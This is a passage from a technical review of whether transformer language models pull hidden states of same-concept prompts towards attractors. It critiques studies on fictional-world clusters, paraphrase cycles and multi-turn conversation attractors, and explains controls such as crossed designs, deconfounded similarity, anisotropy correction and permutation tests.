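Low attention sharpness can also erase distinctions between tokens. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (Gao, Yang and Chen, 2026) simulates tokens that start in random directions. When the sharpness, β, was low, each token averaged over nearly all the others, and they all ended up pointing almost the same way. Researchers call this rank collapse because the token vectors then span little more than one dimension. Above a threshold, small groups formed and attended mostly to themselves. At intermediate values of β, one large cluster absorbed many of the tokens while small ones survived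 around it, and at high values many separate clusters remained. The tokens had no meaning in any of these simulations, so neither the clusters nor the collapse can reflect a shared concept.

High attention weights between two tokens don't guarantee that their vectors are similar. In the model studied in *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention* (Gao, Yang and Chen, 2026), tokens still attend most to similar tokens, but the value matrix flips the sign of the attended vectors, so each token moves away from the tokens it attends to.

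Strong attention between two tokens can make their representations more similar or less similar. In a simple example, two tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and each attends only to the other. The update keeps 70% of a token's vector, adds or subtracts 30% of the other's, and rescales the result. With the same attention weights, the similarity rises to 0.90 after one step if the head adds and falls to −0.35 if it subtracts. Convergence doesn't imply strong attention between particular tokens either, because when all tokens have collapsed to one point, each spreads its attention evenly over the rest.

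### Attention as memory retrieval

The attention formula can also be read in terms of Hopfield networks, which are models of memory that store patterns so that a partial or noisy version of one brings back the whole. *On Sparse Modern Hopfield Model* describes each memory as a local minimum of an energy function, and retrieval as moving downhill from the query to the nearest minimum. These minima are attractors in the strict sense, since nearby states move towards them and return after a small disturbance.

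In *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020), Ramsauer and colleagues introduced a version for continuous vectors. If the columns of X are the stored patterns and ξ is the current state, its update rule is

ξ_new = X · softmax(β·Xᵀξ),

which is the attention formula with the stored patterns as both keys and values, as *Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation* (2024) sets out. Such a network can store exponentially many patterns and retrieve one in a single update.

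The attention update can retrieve one stored pattern or a blend of several, depending on β. For example, suppose the stored patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the state starts at (0.6, 0.4). With β = 10, the first update gives (0.88, 0.12) and the second gives (0.9995, 0.0005), so the state settles near the first pattern and the memory is completed. With β = 1, repeated updates lead to (0.5, 0.5), the average of the two patterns, which erases the difference between them.

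This reading doesn't establish that a language model has an attractor for Middle-earth. In ordinary attention, the stored patterns are the vectors at other positions in the same prompt, so the Gandalf question and the Mount Doom question retrieve from different memories. *Predictive Associative Memory* (2026) similarly says that the framework is useful for memory within a sequence but encodes no relationships between the stored patterns. Trained heads also use separate matrices for queries, keys and values, and the next layer uses new ones. A transformer therefore never has to repeat the same update until the result stops changing, and that repetition is what would make a stored pattern an attractor. Whether prompts about the same concept approach a common attractor across layers is a separate, empirical question.

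### Blocking the paths

The most direct way to test whether context made two hidden representations similar is to block the attention that brings in that context. Researchers set the attention score between two chosen positions to minus infinity before the softmax. This reduces the attention weight between them to zero and shifts that weight to the other positions.

The effect of blocking an attention link is best measured by the gap in similarity between related and unrelated pairs, because the similarity of a related pair can stay the same. In the three-prompt example, blocking the link from the question mark to the word before it leaves all three prompts at (0, 0, 1). The similarity between "Gandalf?" and "Mordor?" stays at 1, so someone who looked only at that pair would conclude that context made no difference. But the similarity between "Gandalf?" and "Butter?" rises from 0.49 to 1,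 which reduces the gap from 0.51 to 0.

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) used blocking on a model that answers questions about images, cutting the links from the final token, where the answer starts, to all the question tokens in every text layer. When the question came after the image, the cut lowered accuracy from 0.588 to 0.532. When the question came first, the cut made no difference, because the final token was getting its information from the image instead.

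The drop was small because information from the question could still reach the final token indirectly, through punctuation and other tokens between the question and the answer. Similarly, in the Tolkien questions, blocking attention from the final question mark to "Gandalf" would leave an indirect route through "the Grey", which can attend to "Gandalf". If the similarity survived, it might still depend on the name. Blocking the intermediate tokens as well removes the indirect route but disrupts more of the computation, and it gave less clean results in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*.

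Blocking any attention link changes the computation somewhat, so a drop in the measured effect means little without a comparison. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) compares different kinds of links within the same layers, using windows of four layers to find where each kind matters. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) studies heads that seem to connect an identity with an associated cultural item. It blocks either the link to that identity or, as a closely matched control, the link to another identity in the same prompt. If the heads do make this connection, only blocking the first link should weaken the association.

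These experiments measure effects on answers, but the same method works on hidden representations. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) applies it to a model that divides images into 576 patches. The patches' states reflect the right object class more clearly in later layers, which could be because patches attend to each other or a by-product of the residual stream and the rescaling steps. The experiment prevents every patch from attending to selected patches of one class at every layer. If correctly classified patches help correct their misclassified neighbours, hiding them should impair the correction. If misclassified patches reinforce each other's errors, hiding them should speed it up.

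## Do prompts about the same concept fall into attractors?

Chytas and Singh, who reported the Tolkien example, propose that a language model's layers pull the hidden representations of prompts about the same concept towards an attractor. This is a stronger claim than that the representations are similar, because it also predicts what happens when one of them is disturbed.

### What an attractor adds to a cluster

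A dynamical system has a set of states and a rule that turns each state into the next one. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that the system approaches from many starting points. It can be a fixed point, which the rule leaves unchanged, or a cycle of states that repeats. The starting points that lead to an attractor form its basin.

The simplest rule with an attractor is a contraction, which brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor:

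‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ c·‖x − y‖ for some c < 1.

For example, repeatedly applying f(x) = x/2 + 3 takes 0 to 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, and takes 20 to 13, then 9.5, then 7.75. Both sequences approach 6. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeatedly applying a contraction leads to the same point from any starting value.

A single contraction therefore can't keep several concepts apart. Keeping them apart takes a rule with several basins, such as "move halfway to 0 or to 10, whichever is nearer". Starting points below 5 lead to 0 and those above 5 lead to 10. This rule shrinks distances within each basin but not across the boundary. For example, 4.9 and 5.1 start 0.2 apart but move to 2.45 and 7.55, which are 5.1 apart.

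If we push a state from 0 to 3 in this example, it returns to 0. If we push it to 6, it goes to 10 instead. States can also form a cluster without being drawn back to it. Suppose every layer added the same vector to all states. Prompts that started close together would still be close together at layer 24, but a state that we pushed away from the others would stay just as far away. Measuring undisturbed states can show that they cluster, but we have to disturb a state to find out whether the cluster is an attractor.

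### Clusters for four fictional worlds

Chytas and Singh gave Llama 3.1 8B seven prompts about each of four fictional worlds: *The Lord of the Rings*, Narnia, Star Wars and Harry Potter. In a two-dimensional plot of the hidden states at layer 24, the prompts formed four groups, one for each world. Other kinds of concept formed groups at other layers: books at layer 18, programming languages at layer 19 and natural languages at layer 27. They found similar groups in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, though at different layers in each model.

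They estimate a concept's attractor as the average hidden state of its prompts. They choose the layer that maximizes the average distance between the concepts' averages minus the average distance from each prompt's hidden state to its own concept's average.

They then passed the four averages through the model's output layer, which converts a hidden state into a score for each token. The top tokens for Harry Potter included "Hogwarts", "London" and the pound sign. Those for *The Lord of the Rings* included "Tolkien", "Auckland" and "NZ", presumably because the films were shot in New Zealand. Some of these tokens weren't in the prompts, and Chytas and Singh conclude that the averages capture the "essence" of each world.

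Some groups contained smaller groups. Arithmetic prompts clustered by the number of digits, then by operation, and then by the number to add or subtract. To test whether the smaller groups mattered, Chytas and Singh gave the model only a number and an arrow, and added an average state from examples of subtracting 1. For three-digit numbers, the model subtracted 1 correctly 84% of the time when the average came from three-digit examples, but only 58% of the time when it came from examples with numbers of all lengths.

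Their theory treats the model as an iterated function system, which is a set of contractions applied over and over. In practice, they approximate all the layers up to the cluster with one contraction,

φ(v) = Mv + t,

where M is a matrix that shrinks every vector and t is a fixed vector. They choose M, t and the number of repetitions so that repeatedly applying φ to the prompts' initial states brings them as close as possible to the actual states at layer 24. They fit a separate map for each concept, and in their plot the predicted states land near the actual ones.

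The averages also have practical uses that require no further training. Chytas and Singh used them to detect questions about fictional authors that a model was supposed to forget. For the hardest set, they could block over 90% of the questions with little loss on other tasks. Subtracting an average for toxic text at layer 16 lowered a toxicity score for Llama 2 7B from 71.6 to 37.7. They also used the method to translate between programming languages, reduce false details in image descriptions and generate more varied training data.

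These applications don't depend on the averages being attractors. Subtracting a vector can change the output as long as later layers respond to that direction. If the layers pulled states back strongly, small changes should have less effect.

### Does one contraction describe the layers?

The good fit of the map φ is weak evidence, because a bad fit would be hard to get. In Llama 3.1 8B, M has 4,096² entries, or about 16.8 million, while there are only 28,672 numbers to match across seven prompts. There is also a trivial solution in which M is zero and t is the concept's average, so φ sends every prompt to the average in one step. This map is a contraction and its error is the spread of the cluster, so a contraction fits any tight cluster, whatever the layers did to produce it.

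The trivial map would succeed even on new prompts, as long as their states fell in the same cluster. A better test would compare the map's intermediate steps with the network's states at intermediate layers, or check whether the map predicts what the network does to a disturbed state. Chytas and Singh don't report either of these tests.

Fitting a separate map for each concept also assumes part of what needs explaining, because we have to know that a prompt is about Narnia before we can choose the Narnia map. The network applies the same weights to every prompt, but has to send prompts about Narnia and Star Wars to different places.

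The layers also have different weights, so they aren't one function repeated. A series of different contractions would still bring states closer together, but the point they move toward could change at every layer.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, give evidence that the individual layers aren't contractions. For 1,000 text samples, they computed each layer's Jacobian, the matrix that converts a tiny change in the layer's input into the resulting change in its output. They found expanding directions at every depth of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 5 to 19, between 17% and 30% of the average Jacobian's eigenvalues had a magnitude above 1. If a layer contracted distances for all these inputs, its average Jacobian would have no eigenvalues that large.

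Several layers together can still contract distances even if each layer expands some of them. Suppose one layer doubles x and divides y by 10, and the next divides x by 10 and doubles y. Each layer stretches one coordinate, but together they shrink both to a fifth of their original size. When Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of all 32 layers, they found that nearly all the effect of a disturbance ended up in about seven of the 4,096 directions. Training seems to produce much of this narrowing. In OLMo 3 7B, another open model, the same measure fell from about 326 directions before training to about 42 afterwards.

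This is compatible with contraction in most directions, but the measure depends only on the relative sizes of the effects. A map that multiplies x by 50 and y by 0.01 has the same kind of narrowing but moves most pairs of points farther apart. The Jacobians also leave out attention to other tokens, which is important for the Tolkien questions, because Fernando and Guitchounts ran each layer on a single token at a time.

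Nikolaou and colleagues' distance measurements are further evidence that the layers don't act as a single contraction on all prompts. If the layers contracted Euclidean distances, the smallest distance between prompts would fall with depth, but in Llama 3.1 8B it rose. The layers could still contract distances within separate basins, or under a measure that ignores the growing length of the vectors.

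### Which hidden states did they compare?

Chytas and Singh describe the collapse as a large drop in the distance between prompts, measured from layer 0 (before any processing) to the layer where the cluster forms. Such a drop is possible at some token positions but not others, and they don't specify which position they used. Their appendix refers only to "the hidden state" of a prompt.

Both Tolkien questions end in a question mark, so the distance between their hidden states at the last position is zero at layer 0, and no later layer can reduce it. If Chytas and Singh averaged the states of all tokens instead, the distance would start above zero and could shrink. But then the vectors for "Gandalf" and "Mount Doom" would contribute directly to the average, and word statistics alone could make those vectors similar.

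The tokens read from the averages fit that explanation well. Auckland appears in articles about the Tolkien films, and the pound sign appears in texts about Britain. The top tokens for Narnia include "Tolkien", the surname of a friend of C. S. Lewis, who wrote the Narnia books. These tokens look more like words that often appear near "Narnia" than a description of what distinguishes Narnia from Middle-earth.

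The plot of the four worlds may also exaggerate how separate they are. It uses t-SNE, which, like UMAP, preserves close neighbours better than larger distances, so a wide gap in the plot may correspond to a small difference in the network. Choosing the layer with the greatest separation exaggerates it further. To estimate by how much, one could assign the 28 prompts to four groups at random, choose the layer that best separates those groups, and repeat this many times.

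Chytas and Singh also have evidence that doesn't depend on t-SNE. They plotted the cosine similarities between questions about fictional authors, with 20 questions per author. Questions about the same author were visibly more similar, most clearly at layer 24. But these questions probably repeat the author's name, so the raw token embeddings still need to be compared to test whether the repetition explains the similarity.

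### Do disturbed states return?

Fernando and Guitchounts came closer to testing for an attractor in an earlier study, *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), because they disturbed the hidden states. They recorded the last-token states of 1,000 Wikipedia passages in Llama 3.1 8B and found the plane defined by the two directions in which these states varied most across all layers. They then ran the model on one sentence, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that", and replaced its state at a chosen layer with a point from a grid on the plane, which they called teleporting. They followed the teleported state through the next 12 half-layers, where attention and the MLP each count as one half-layer.

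When the state was replaced at layer 7, 15 or 23, it moved back towards its original path. After a replacement at layer 0, it often ended up far from that path, and the result at layer 31 was even worse. But layer 31 is the last layer, so the state had almost no processing left in which to return.

A later conference abstract on the same work, *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025), reports that states moved back towards their original positions after a disturbance at layer 0 or 7. After disturbances at later layers, they moved systematically, but not towards those positions. The two accounts agree only about layer 7. They conflict about layer 23, which is right before the layer where the fictional worlds form clusters.

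The 2026 Jacobians make the abstract's account of the later layers more plausible. Fernando and Guitchounts found that late layers change their input less, and a layer that changes its input little will also preserve most of a disturbance to it.

Even at layer 7, the results could have explanations other than an attractor. Each replacement state has the chosen values in two directions and the average value in the other 4,094, so teleporting erases nearly everything the original state contained. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that the model may respond differently to subtler changes. A state can also return to its original place on the plane while remaining far from the original state in other directions. And if they replaced the state only at the last position, later layers could rebuild it without a basin, by copying information about the original sentence from the earlier tokens,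 as in the attention examples.

The experiment also wasn't designed to test for concept attractors, since it followed a single sentence. A direct test would push the state of the Gandalf question towards the Narnia cluster by increasing amounts. If both clusters are attractors, the state should return to the Tolkien cluster after small pushes and move to the Narnia cluster after pushes beyond some threshold. If the final displacement instead grows in proportion to the push, the test would show no sign of a boundary between basins. The test should also push the states of unrelated prompts by the same amounts, because a network that damps all disturbances would make any state appear to return.

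### Paraphrases of an identity document

*Identity as Attractor* (Vasilenko, 2026) used better controls than the study of fictional worlds, but didn't disturb any states. The original document was 609 words long, mostly in Russian, and defined the identity, priorities and memory of an AI agent called YAR. Vasilenko compared it with seven hand-written paraphrases that kept the content but changed the wording and organisation. Seven control documents had a similar length and the same format, but described other agents, such as a financial analyst and a fitness coach.

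Vasilenko ran the documents through the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and averaged each document's hidden states over all its tokens. The table gives average cosine distances (1 minus cosine similarity).

| Layer | Among the original and its paraphrases | Between these and the controls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0106 | 0.0260 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 0.0121 | 0.0329 | 2.7 |
| 24 | 0.0070 | 0.0221 | 3.2 |

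The paraphrases were much closer to each other than to the controls, and the ratio grew with depth. Gemma 2 9B also separated the two groups at all three layers.

Vasilenko reports effect sizes of about 1.9, measured as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. These values seem too low. They match the result of dividing by the standard deviation of all the distances together, which is increased by the difference between the groups. Dividing by the standard deviation within each group, as is usual, gives between 4.1 and 4.4. The reported p-values, which are below 10⁻²⁷, are too small because the 84 distances in each comparison come from only 15 documents and so aren't independent.

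Vasilenko also tested whether the format could explain the result. Three more controls had the same eleven section headings and the same commands as the original, but described different agents. In Llama, matching the format closed 24% to 34% of the gap, depending on the layer. The new controls were still more than twice as far from the original and its paraphrases as these were from one another, so format explains only part of the separation.

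The effect disappeared when Vasilenko used the last token's state instead of the average. At layer 8, the mean distance was 0.234 among the original and its paraphrases and 0.238 between them and the controls, and the differences at the other layers weren't significant either. Shortening the documents to 512 or 256 tokens didn't bring the effect back. Vasilenko's explanation is that the last state mainly encodes what is likely to come next, while information about the document is spread over many positions.

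This matters for the attractor claim because the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole document. If the layers pulled everything with this meaning towards one point, we might expect to see that effect in the last token. Averages over all tokens can separate documents simply because paraphrases share much of their vocabulary. Vasilenko took no measurements before layer 8, so we don't know whether the averaged token embeddings would already separate the documents.

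Seven paraphrases of the financial analyst's document also clustered, so the effect is not specific to the YAR document. They were an average distance of 0.0084 apart at layer 24, compared with 0.0285 between different agents. Vasilenko accepts that paraphrases of any coherent document would probably cluster like this. The YAR paraphrases were slightly closer together than the analyst's, but the YAR document was also about four times as long.

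A five-sentence summary of the YAR document gives a rough test of how wide a basin would have to be. At layer 24, the summary's distance from the centre of the cluster was 0.069, about ten times the typical distance between paraphrases. The content mattered, since the summary was closer than all 30 random excerpts of similar length, which averaged 0.359. But if there is a basin around the cluster, either the summary starts outside it or the network has too few layers to bring the summary to the cluster.

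Vasilenko uses "attractor-like geometry" to describe the finding that documents with the same meaning occupy a small region. Despite the word "attractor" in the paper's title, Vasilenko explicitly makes no claim that individual token states move towards a fixed point.

### Attractors in generated text

The idea of an attractor fits better when a model repeatedly processes its own output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then to paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. If P is the model's paraphrasing step, the texts follow

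Tₙ₊₁ = P(Tₙ),

which is one rule applied again and again.

The texts tended to alternate between two versions rather than drift further and further from the original. In one sentence, for example, the filibuster was a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9.

Wang and colleagues scored this as 1 minus the average edit distance between each text and the one two rounds before. On English sentences, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.86. A text that never changed would also score 1, so the score alone doesn't establish a cycle. But Wang and colleagues also compared all pairs of rounds and found that texts from even rounds resembled each other, as did texts from odd rounds.

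The cycle also continued when Wang and colleagues chose one of four prompts at random in each round, and when they alternated between four models. They suggest that it arises because paraphrasing is reversible. If A and B are each the model's most likely paraphrase of the other, repeated paraphrasing tends to alternate between them. They found similar cycles in other reversible tasks, such as translating a text into another language and back.

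Chytas and Singh cite these cycles as a sign that language models behave like iterated function systems. However, each state in these cycles is a text. The model writes a complete paraphrase in each round and then starts again from the first layer, so the cycles could occur whether or not the layers pull hidden states towards attractors. The cycles also involve wording more than concepts, because the instruction to paraphrase keeps the meaning roughly constant.

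Long conversations between models can also settle into particular states. In 2025, Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" state in which two instances of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for similar tendencies in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each response into a vector with a separate text-embedding model and subtracted the average vector for its topic. When a model debated another copy of itself, the conversations started in a common region and moved towards a region characteristic of that model.

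Ko and Geiping support this with a separation score, and treat values above 1 as evidence that a model's endings are distinct from those of its nearest neighbour. But the score can't be below 1. Working through their definition gives

S = 1 + W_B/W_A + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²/W_A,

where μ is the average ending of model A or B and W is the spread of its endings around that average. Two models with the same average and the same spread would score 2. Four of the eight models in their results score less than that, so the numbers alone don't establish that the regions are separate.

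Better evidence comes from the settings that Ko and Geiping repeated with three different random seeds, where conversations ended in comparable regions. The models also separated without the assigned roles of supporter and opponent. When different models debated each other, each model's trajectory shifted towards its partner's region, and Claude Haiku 4.5 influenced its partners more than most models did.

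These regions are nearly the opposite of concept attractors. Ko and Geiping subtract the topic average, which leaves mostly each model's style and habits, so two debates about unrelated topics can end in the same region because the same model wrote both.

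## Which comparisons separate a shared feature from overlap among the test inputs?

Chytas and Singh's prompts about the same fictional world shared a subject, but they probably also shared names and phrases that often occur together. To find out which makes the hidden representations similar, we need pairs of prompts that share one without the other.

### A crossed design

Suppose the latent feature is the fictional world and the surface form is the template, the fixed wording around the name. We can then compare "Who is Gandalf?" with four other prompts. Aslan is a lion in Narnia, and Cair Paravel is a castle there. The similarities are invented.

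| Second prompt | Same world? | Same template? | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one fact about Mordor. | yes | no | 0.62 |
| Who is Aslan? | no | yes | 0.58 |
| Who is Frodo? | yes | yes | 0.80 |
| Name one fact about Cair Paravel. | no | no | 0.40 |

The first pair's score of 0.62 does not by itself show that the network recognises Middle-earth, because a question about Narnia reaches 0.58 just by having the same template. A prompt that shares neither the world nor the template reaches 0.40.

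The effect of the shared world is the average increase when the world matches and the template stays the same or stays different:

½ · [(0.62 − 0.40) + (0.80 − 0.58)] = 0.22.

The effect of the shared template is

½ · [(0.58 − 0.40) + (0.80 − 0.62)] = 0.18.

It is better to report the two increases separately, because their average can be misleading when they differ. With similarities of 0.42, 0.58, 0.98 and 0.40 in the same order, the average effect of the shared world is 0.21, almost the same as before, but nearly all of it comes from prompts with the same template. When the templates differ, sharing a world adds only 0.02, so prompts that look different hardly converge.

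### What to match

A crossed design controls only for the properties it varies. In the table, the prompts about Middle-earth also contain names that appear near the same words in ordinary text, so these word statistics alone could produce the effect of 0.22.

If the comparison uses last-token states, the prompts need to end in the same token. Two of the prompts above end in a question mark and two in a full stop, so part of the template effect comes from the different starting embeddings. Ending every prompt with the same word would remove this difference. Prompt length also matters, especially when states are averaged over all tokens, because a name contributes less in a longer prompt.

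How closely the control prompts should match the test prompts in topic depends on the claim. If the claim is that a network recognises Gandalf from a description of him, the control prompts should describe other characters from the same books. If the controls were about tax law, a network that recognised only the topic would pass the test.

Vocabulary is the hardest to match because the words express the feature. We can get around this by using invented words and defining them only in the prompt. For example, each prompt could begin with a glossary that assigns eight made-up names to two made-up countries, and end with a question about one of the names. If we reassign the names at random for each glossary, "Tavo" and "Brill" will be from the same country in some prompts and from different countries in others, so the network can't have learned from its training data which names belong together.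 Models also split invented words into familiar pieces, which may have associations of their own, and random assignment helps with this too.

But invented words don't rule out copying. If the glossary places both Tavo and Brill in "Ostrel", an attention head can copy the vector for "Ostrel" to both questions and make their states more similar. Describing the country in different words in each prompt would make such copying harder, but it would also reintroduce ordinary word statistics.

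### Correcting for the similarity of the inputs

Researchers can't always match their inputs, particularly if they use natural photos or text. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, propose a statistical correction instead. It starts from a representational similarity matrix K, a table of the similarity between the hidden representations of every pair of test inputs. A second matrix, K⁰, contains the similarities between the raw inputs. The corrected matrix is

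dK = K − α·K⁰, with α = Σ K⁰ᵢⱼ·Kᵢⱼ / Σ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)²,

where the sums run over all pairs. This is a linear regression, and dK is the part of the hidden similarity that the input similarity doesn't predict.

For example, suppose three pairs have input similarities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 and hidden similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6. Then α is 1.24, and multiplying the input similarities by α gives predicted hidden similarities of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.25. The first pair is slightly below its prediction and the second matches it. The third is 0.35 above its prediction, so it is the only pair that needs an explanation beyond the inputs.

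Cui and colleagues used the correction to compare networks with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures the agreement between two networks' similarity matrices and equals 1 for a perfect match. They created two random networks by adding large amounts of noise to the weights of an image classifier. On 20 photos, the first layers of these two networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original classifier and a version fine-tuned on similar photos. Both random networks preserved much of the similarity present in the pixels. After the correction, the CKA was 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained ones.

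The correction also helped with text. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian and expected the model to change more for languages less like English. The rank correlation between a language's similarity to English and the fine-tuned model's similarity to the original was −0.36 before the correction and 0.92 after it, though this is based on only four languages.

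However, the corrected CKA worked poorly in deep layers. Cui and colleagues compared 50 classifiers trained on small photos with one trained on a larger dataset, and checked whether the scores were higher than for random networks. The corrected CKA passed this test for every classifier in the first four of eight blocks of layers, but for at most 4% of them in the last four. The networks' deeper representations may differ because the two datasets contain different classes. But Cui and colleagues also note that the regression assumes the input similarity is simply added to everything else, which may not be true in deep layers. This is a problem for the Tolkien example, which concerns layer 24 of 32.

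The correction can also remove too much. Texts about the same world tend to share words, so if K⁰ measures shared words, the regression may attribute some of the shared world's effect to vocabulary. A small remaining effect is then hard to interpret. A crossed design can instead vary world and vocabulary separately.

### High similarity from different features

Comparing similarity matrices is called representational similarity analysis. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) shows that two networks can get a high score even if they rely on completely different features. The researchers trained one network to classify ordinary photos in ten categories, and another on the same photos with one pixel changed in each, at a location that depended on the category. The second network learned to use only that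 pixel, so it classified the modified photos perfectly but performed near chance on the originals.

Dujmović and colleagues chose the pixel locations so that categories with similar representations in the ordinary network had pixels close together. When they tested both networks on the modified photos, the two similarity matrices agreed almost as well as those of two ordinary networks. The agreement was much lower when they used unrelated pixel locations or tested the networks on the original photos.

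A similar network that relied on a small patch in each image matched recordings from the visual cortex of macaques as well as an ordinary image classifier did. The researchers had fitted the patch locations to the representation they wanted to imitate, so the coincidence looks unlikely in practice. But in a further test, they only placed the pixels for animate things near each other and away from those for inanimate things, with smaller groups for faces and bodies, and the network still matched human brain recordings as well as one trained on natural images did. Natural categories have a similar hierarchy in many properties at once, including shape, colour and texture.

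If two language models' similarity matrices agreed for the four fictional worlds, we still wouldn't know what either model had detected. Both could group the prompts by world, or one could group them by world and the other by vocabulary. To tell these apart, we need test prompts that fall into different groups when sorted by world than when sorted by vocabulary. Dujmović and colleagues recommend building a separate similarity matrix for each hypothesis and comparing the network's matrix with all of them. They warn that regression and balanced stimuli may not be enough when researchers don't know the relevant confounds.

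The later critique *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* reports that a small, unrepresentative group of neurons can produce similar decoding behaviour. Standard alignment scores therefore can't distinguish networks that share a circuit from networks whose combined outputs look the same.

The size of a similarity effect is also a poor measure of how well a network has learned a feature. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained many small networks to output two features of varying difficulty. Some features dominated the similarity scores, so networks trained on the same pair of features did not always have the most similar representations. A feature that a network computes accurately may therefore contribute little to the similarity between its hidden representations.

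### Low similarity without a change in function

The opposite error is to conclude that two networks do different things because their similarities differ. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four neurons. Each input is a compass direction. The neurons' preferred directions are 90° apart, and a neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or 0 if that cosine is negative.

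If the preferred directions are exactly east, north, west and south, the input "east" produces (1, 0, 0, 0) and "north" produces (0, 1, 0, 0). Their similarity is 0. If we rotate all four preferred directions by 45°, each input activates two neurons at 0.71. East and north now have one active neuron in common, so their similarity is 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5. For a rotation by an angle φ between 0° and 90°, the similarity is

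sin φ · cos φ,

which ranges from 0 to 0.5. A linear readout with suitably rotated weights can recover the input perfectly in every case, so the rotation makes no difference to any task that treats all directions alike.

The same effect can occur within one network. With the neurons in their original positions, north-east and north-west have a similarity of 0.5. East and north are also 90° apart, but their similarity is different, only because of where the inputs lie relative to the neurons. This alone could increase the similarity of a single pair by 0.22, which is a reason to average over many pairs.

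Adding neurons reduces the problem. If the neurons respond to the same range of directions as before, the similarity varies by

(2/n) · tan(π/n)

for n neurons, when n is a multiple of four. This is 0.50 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. But the variation remains noticeable in larger networks if each neuron responds to only a narrow range. Training can also reduce the effective number of neurons. In one experiment, 15 neurons lined up along just four directions.

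Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the effect in image networks too. They trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce rotated copies of a handwritten character. The similarity between the hidden representations of two rotations depended on how the neurons happened to be positioned (r = 0.76), but the reconstruction error didn't (r = 0.03). They note that Cui and colleagues' correction can't generally remove this dependence.

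*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) finds the same asymmetry with a different measure. Pairs of networks with representational similarity near 1 almost always performed similarly, but so did many pairs with low similarity.

### When all pairs look similar

Researchers call representations anisotropic when a large shared component makes every pair of inputs look similar. They usually measure this by the average cosine similarity of random pairs. *Lost in State Space* (2026) cites an average of about 0.99 for sentence vectors from BERT, an early transformer, and reports 0.9999 for the internal states of Mamba-130M, a language model that keeps a running state instead of using attention.

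Current transformers are affected to different degrees. Adler and colleagues computed an average vector for each vocabulary item and found that these vectors cluster far from the origin. In GPT-2, a typical vector's distance from their centre was about 0.8 times the centre's distance from the origin in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times at the last layer. If the deviations from the centre are roughly perpendicular to it and to each other, unrelated tokens have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 in the earlier layers and 0.9 at the last. In the deeper layers of Gemma 2, the same ratio of distances was 0.6 to 0.7. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the token embeddings of six modern language models and found that those of GPT-OSS-120B were about 60 times as anisotropic as those of the next most anisotropic model.

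Anisotropy also shrinks the effects in a crossed design. Suppose the vectors behind the invented similarities have length 1, and we add the same perpendicular vector of length 3 to all of them. The similarities become 0.962, 0.958, 0.980 and 0.940, and the effect of the shared world falls from 0.22 to 0.022, although the differences between the prompts' vectors do not change. If we compare this effect across layers without correcting for anisotropy, we could therefore conclude that the network loses a feature when only the common component has grown.

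The usual correction is to subtract the average vector before computing cosine similarities. The average should come from a large, varied set of texts, not just the test prompts. With only two prompts, subtracting their own average makes their vectors exact opposites, with a similarity of −1, regardless of their content.

Subtracting the average doesn't help if a few entries are much larger and more variable than the rest. The centred vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have opposite second entries, but their cosine similarity is 0.98 because the first entry dominates. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found such dominant dimensions in the speech model wav2vec2, where random pairs had an average similarity of 0.46. Two common remedies are dividing each entry by its standard deviation, which gives all dimensions equal weight, and removing the directions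 with the most variation. Either step may weaken the feature under study, so it helps to report results with and without it.

### Untrained networks and shuffled labels

An untrained network with the same architecture shows how much similarity arises without learning. It gives each token a random embedding, so "Gandalf" is no closer to "Mordor" than to "butter", but prompts with the same words and template still get similar states. If the untrained network shows the same effect as the trained one, as happened for equal boards in Vafa and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments on Othello, learning can't explain it.

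How researchers randomise the weights can affect the result. Cui and colleagues used networks with added noise and networks whose trained weights they had shuffled within each layer. In the third block, the uncorrected CKA distinguished all the trained classifiers from the shuffled networks but none from the noisy ones.

A trained network that exceeds this baseline has learned something relevant, but it may have learned only which words occur together. Averaged token embeddings from the trained model are a better control for word co-occurrence. Training on random labels can show how much the representations converge because of the targets alone.

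Permutation tests address a different problem, that a high score can occur by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that chance similarity between two unrelated models can be substantial. For many scores, including CKA, it grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. It also grows with the number of layers when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, as they often do.

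Their solution is to shuffle which input in one model corresponds to which input in the other, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. If they shuffle K times, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data) / (K + 1).

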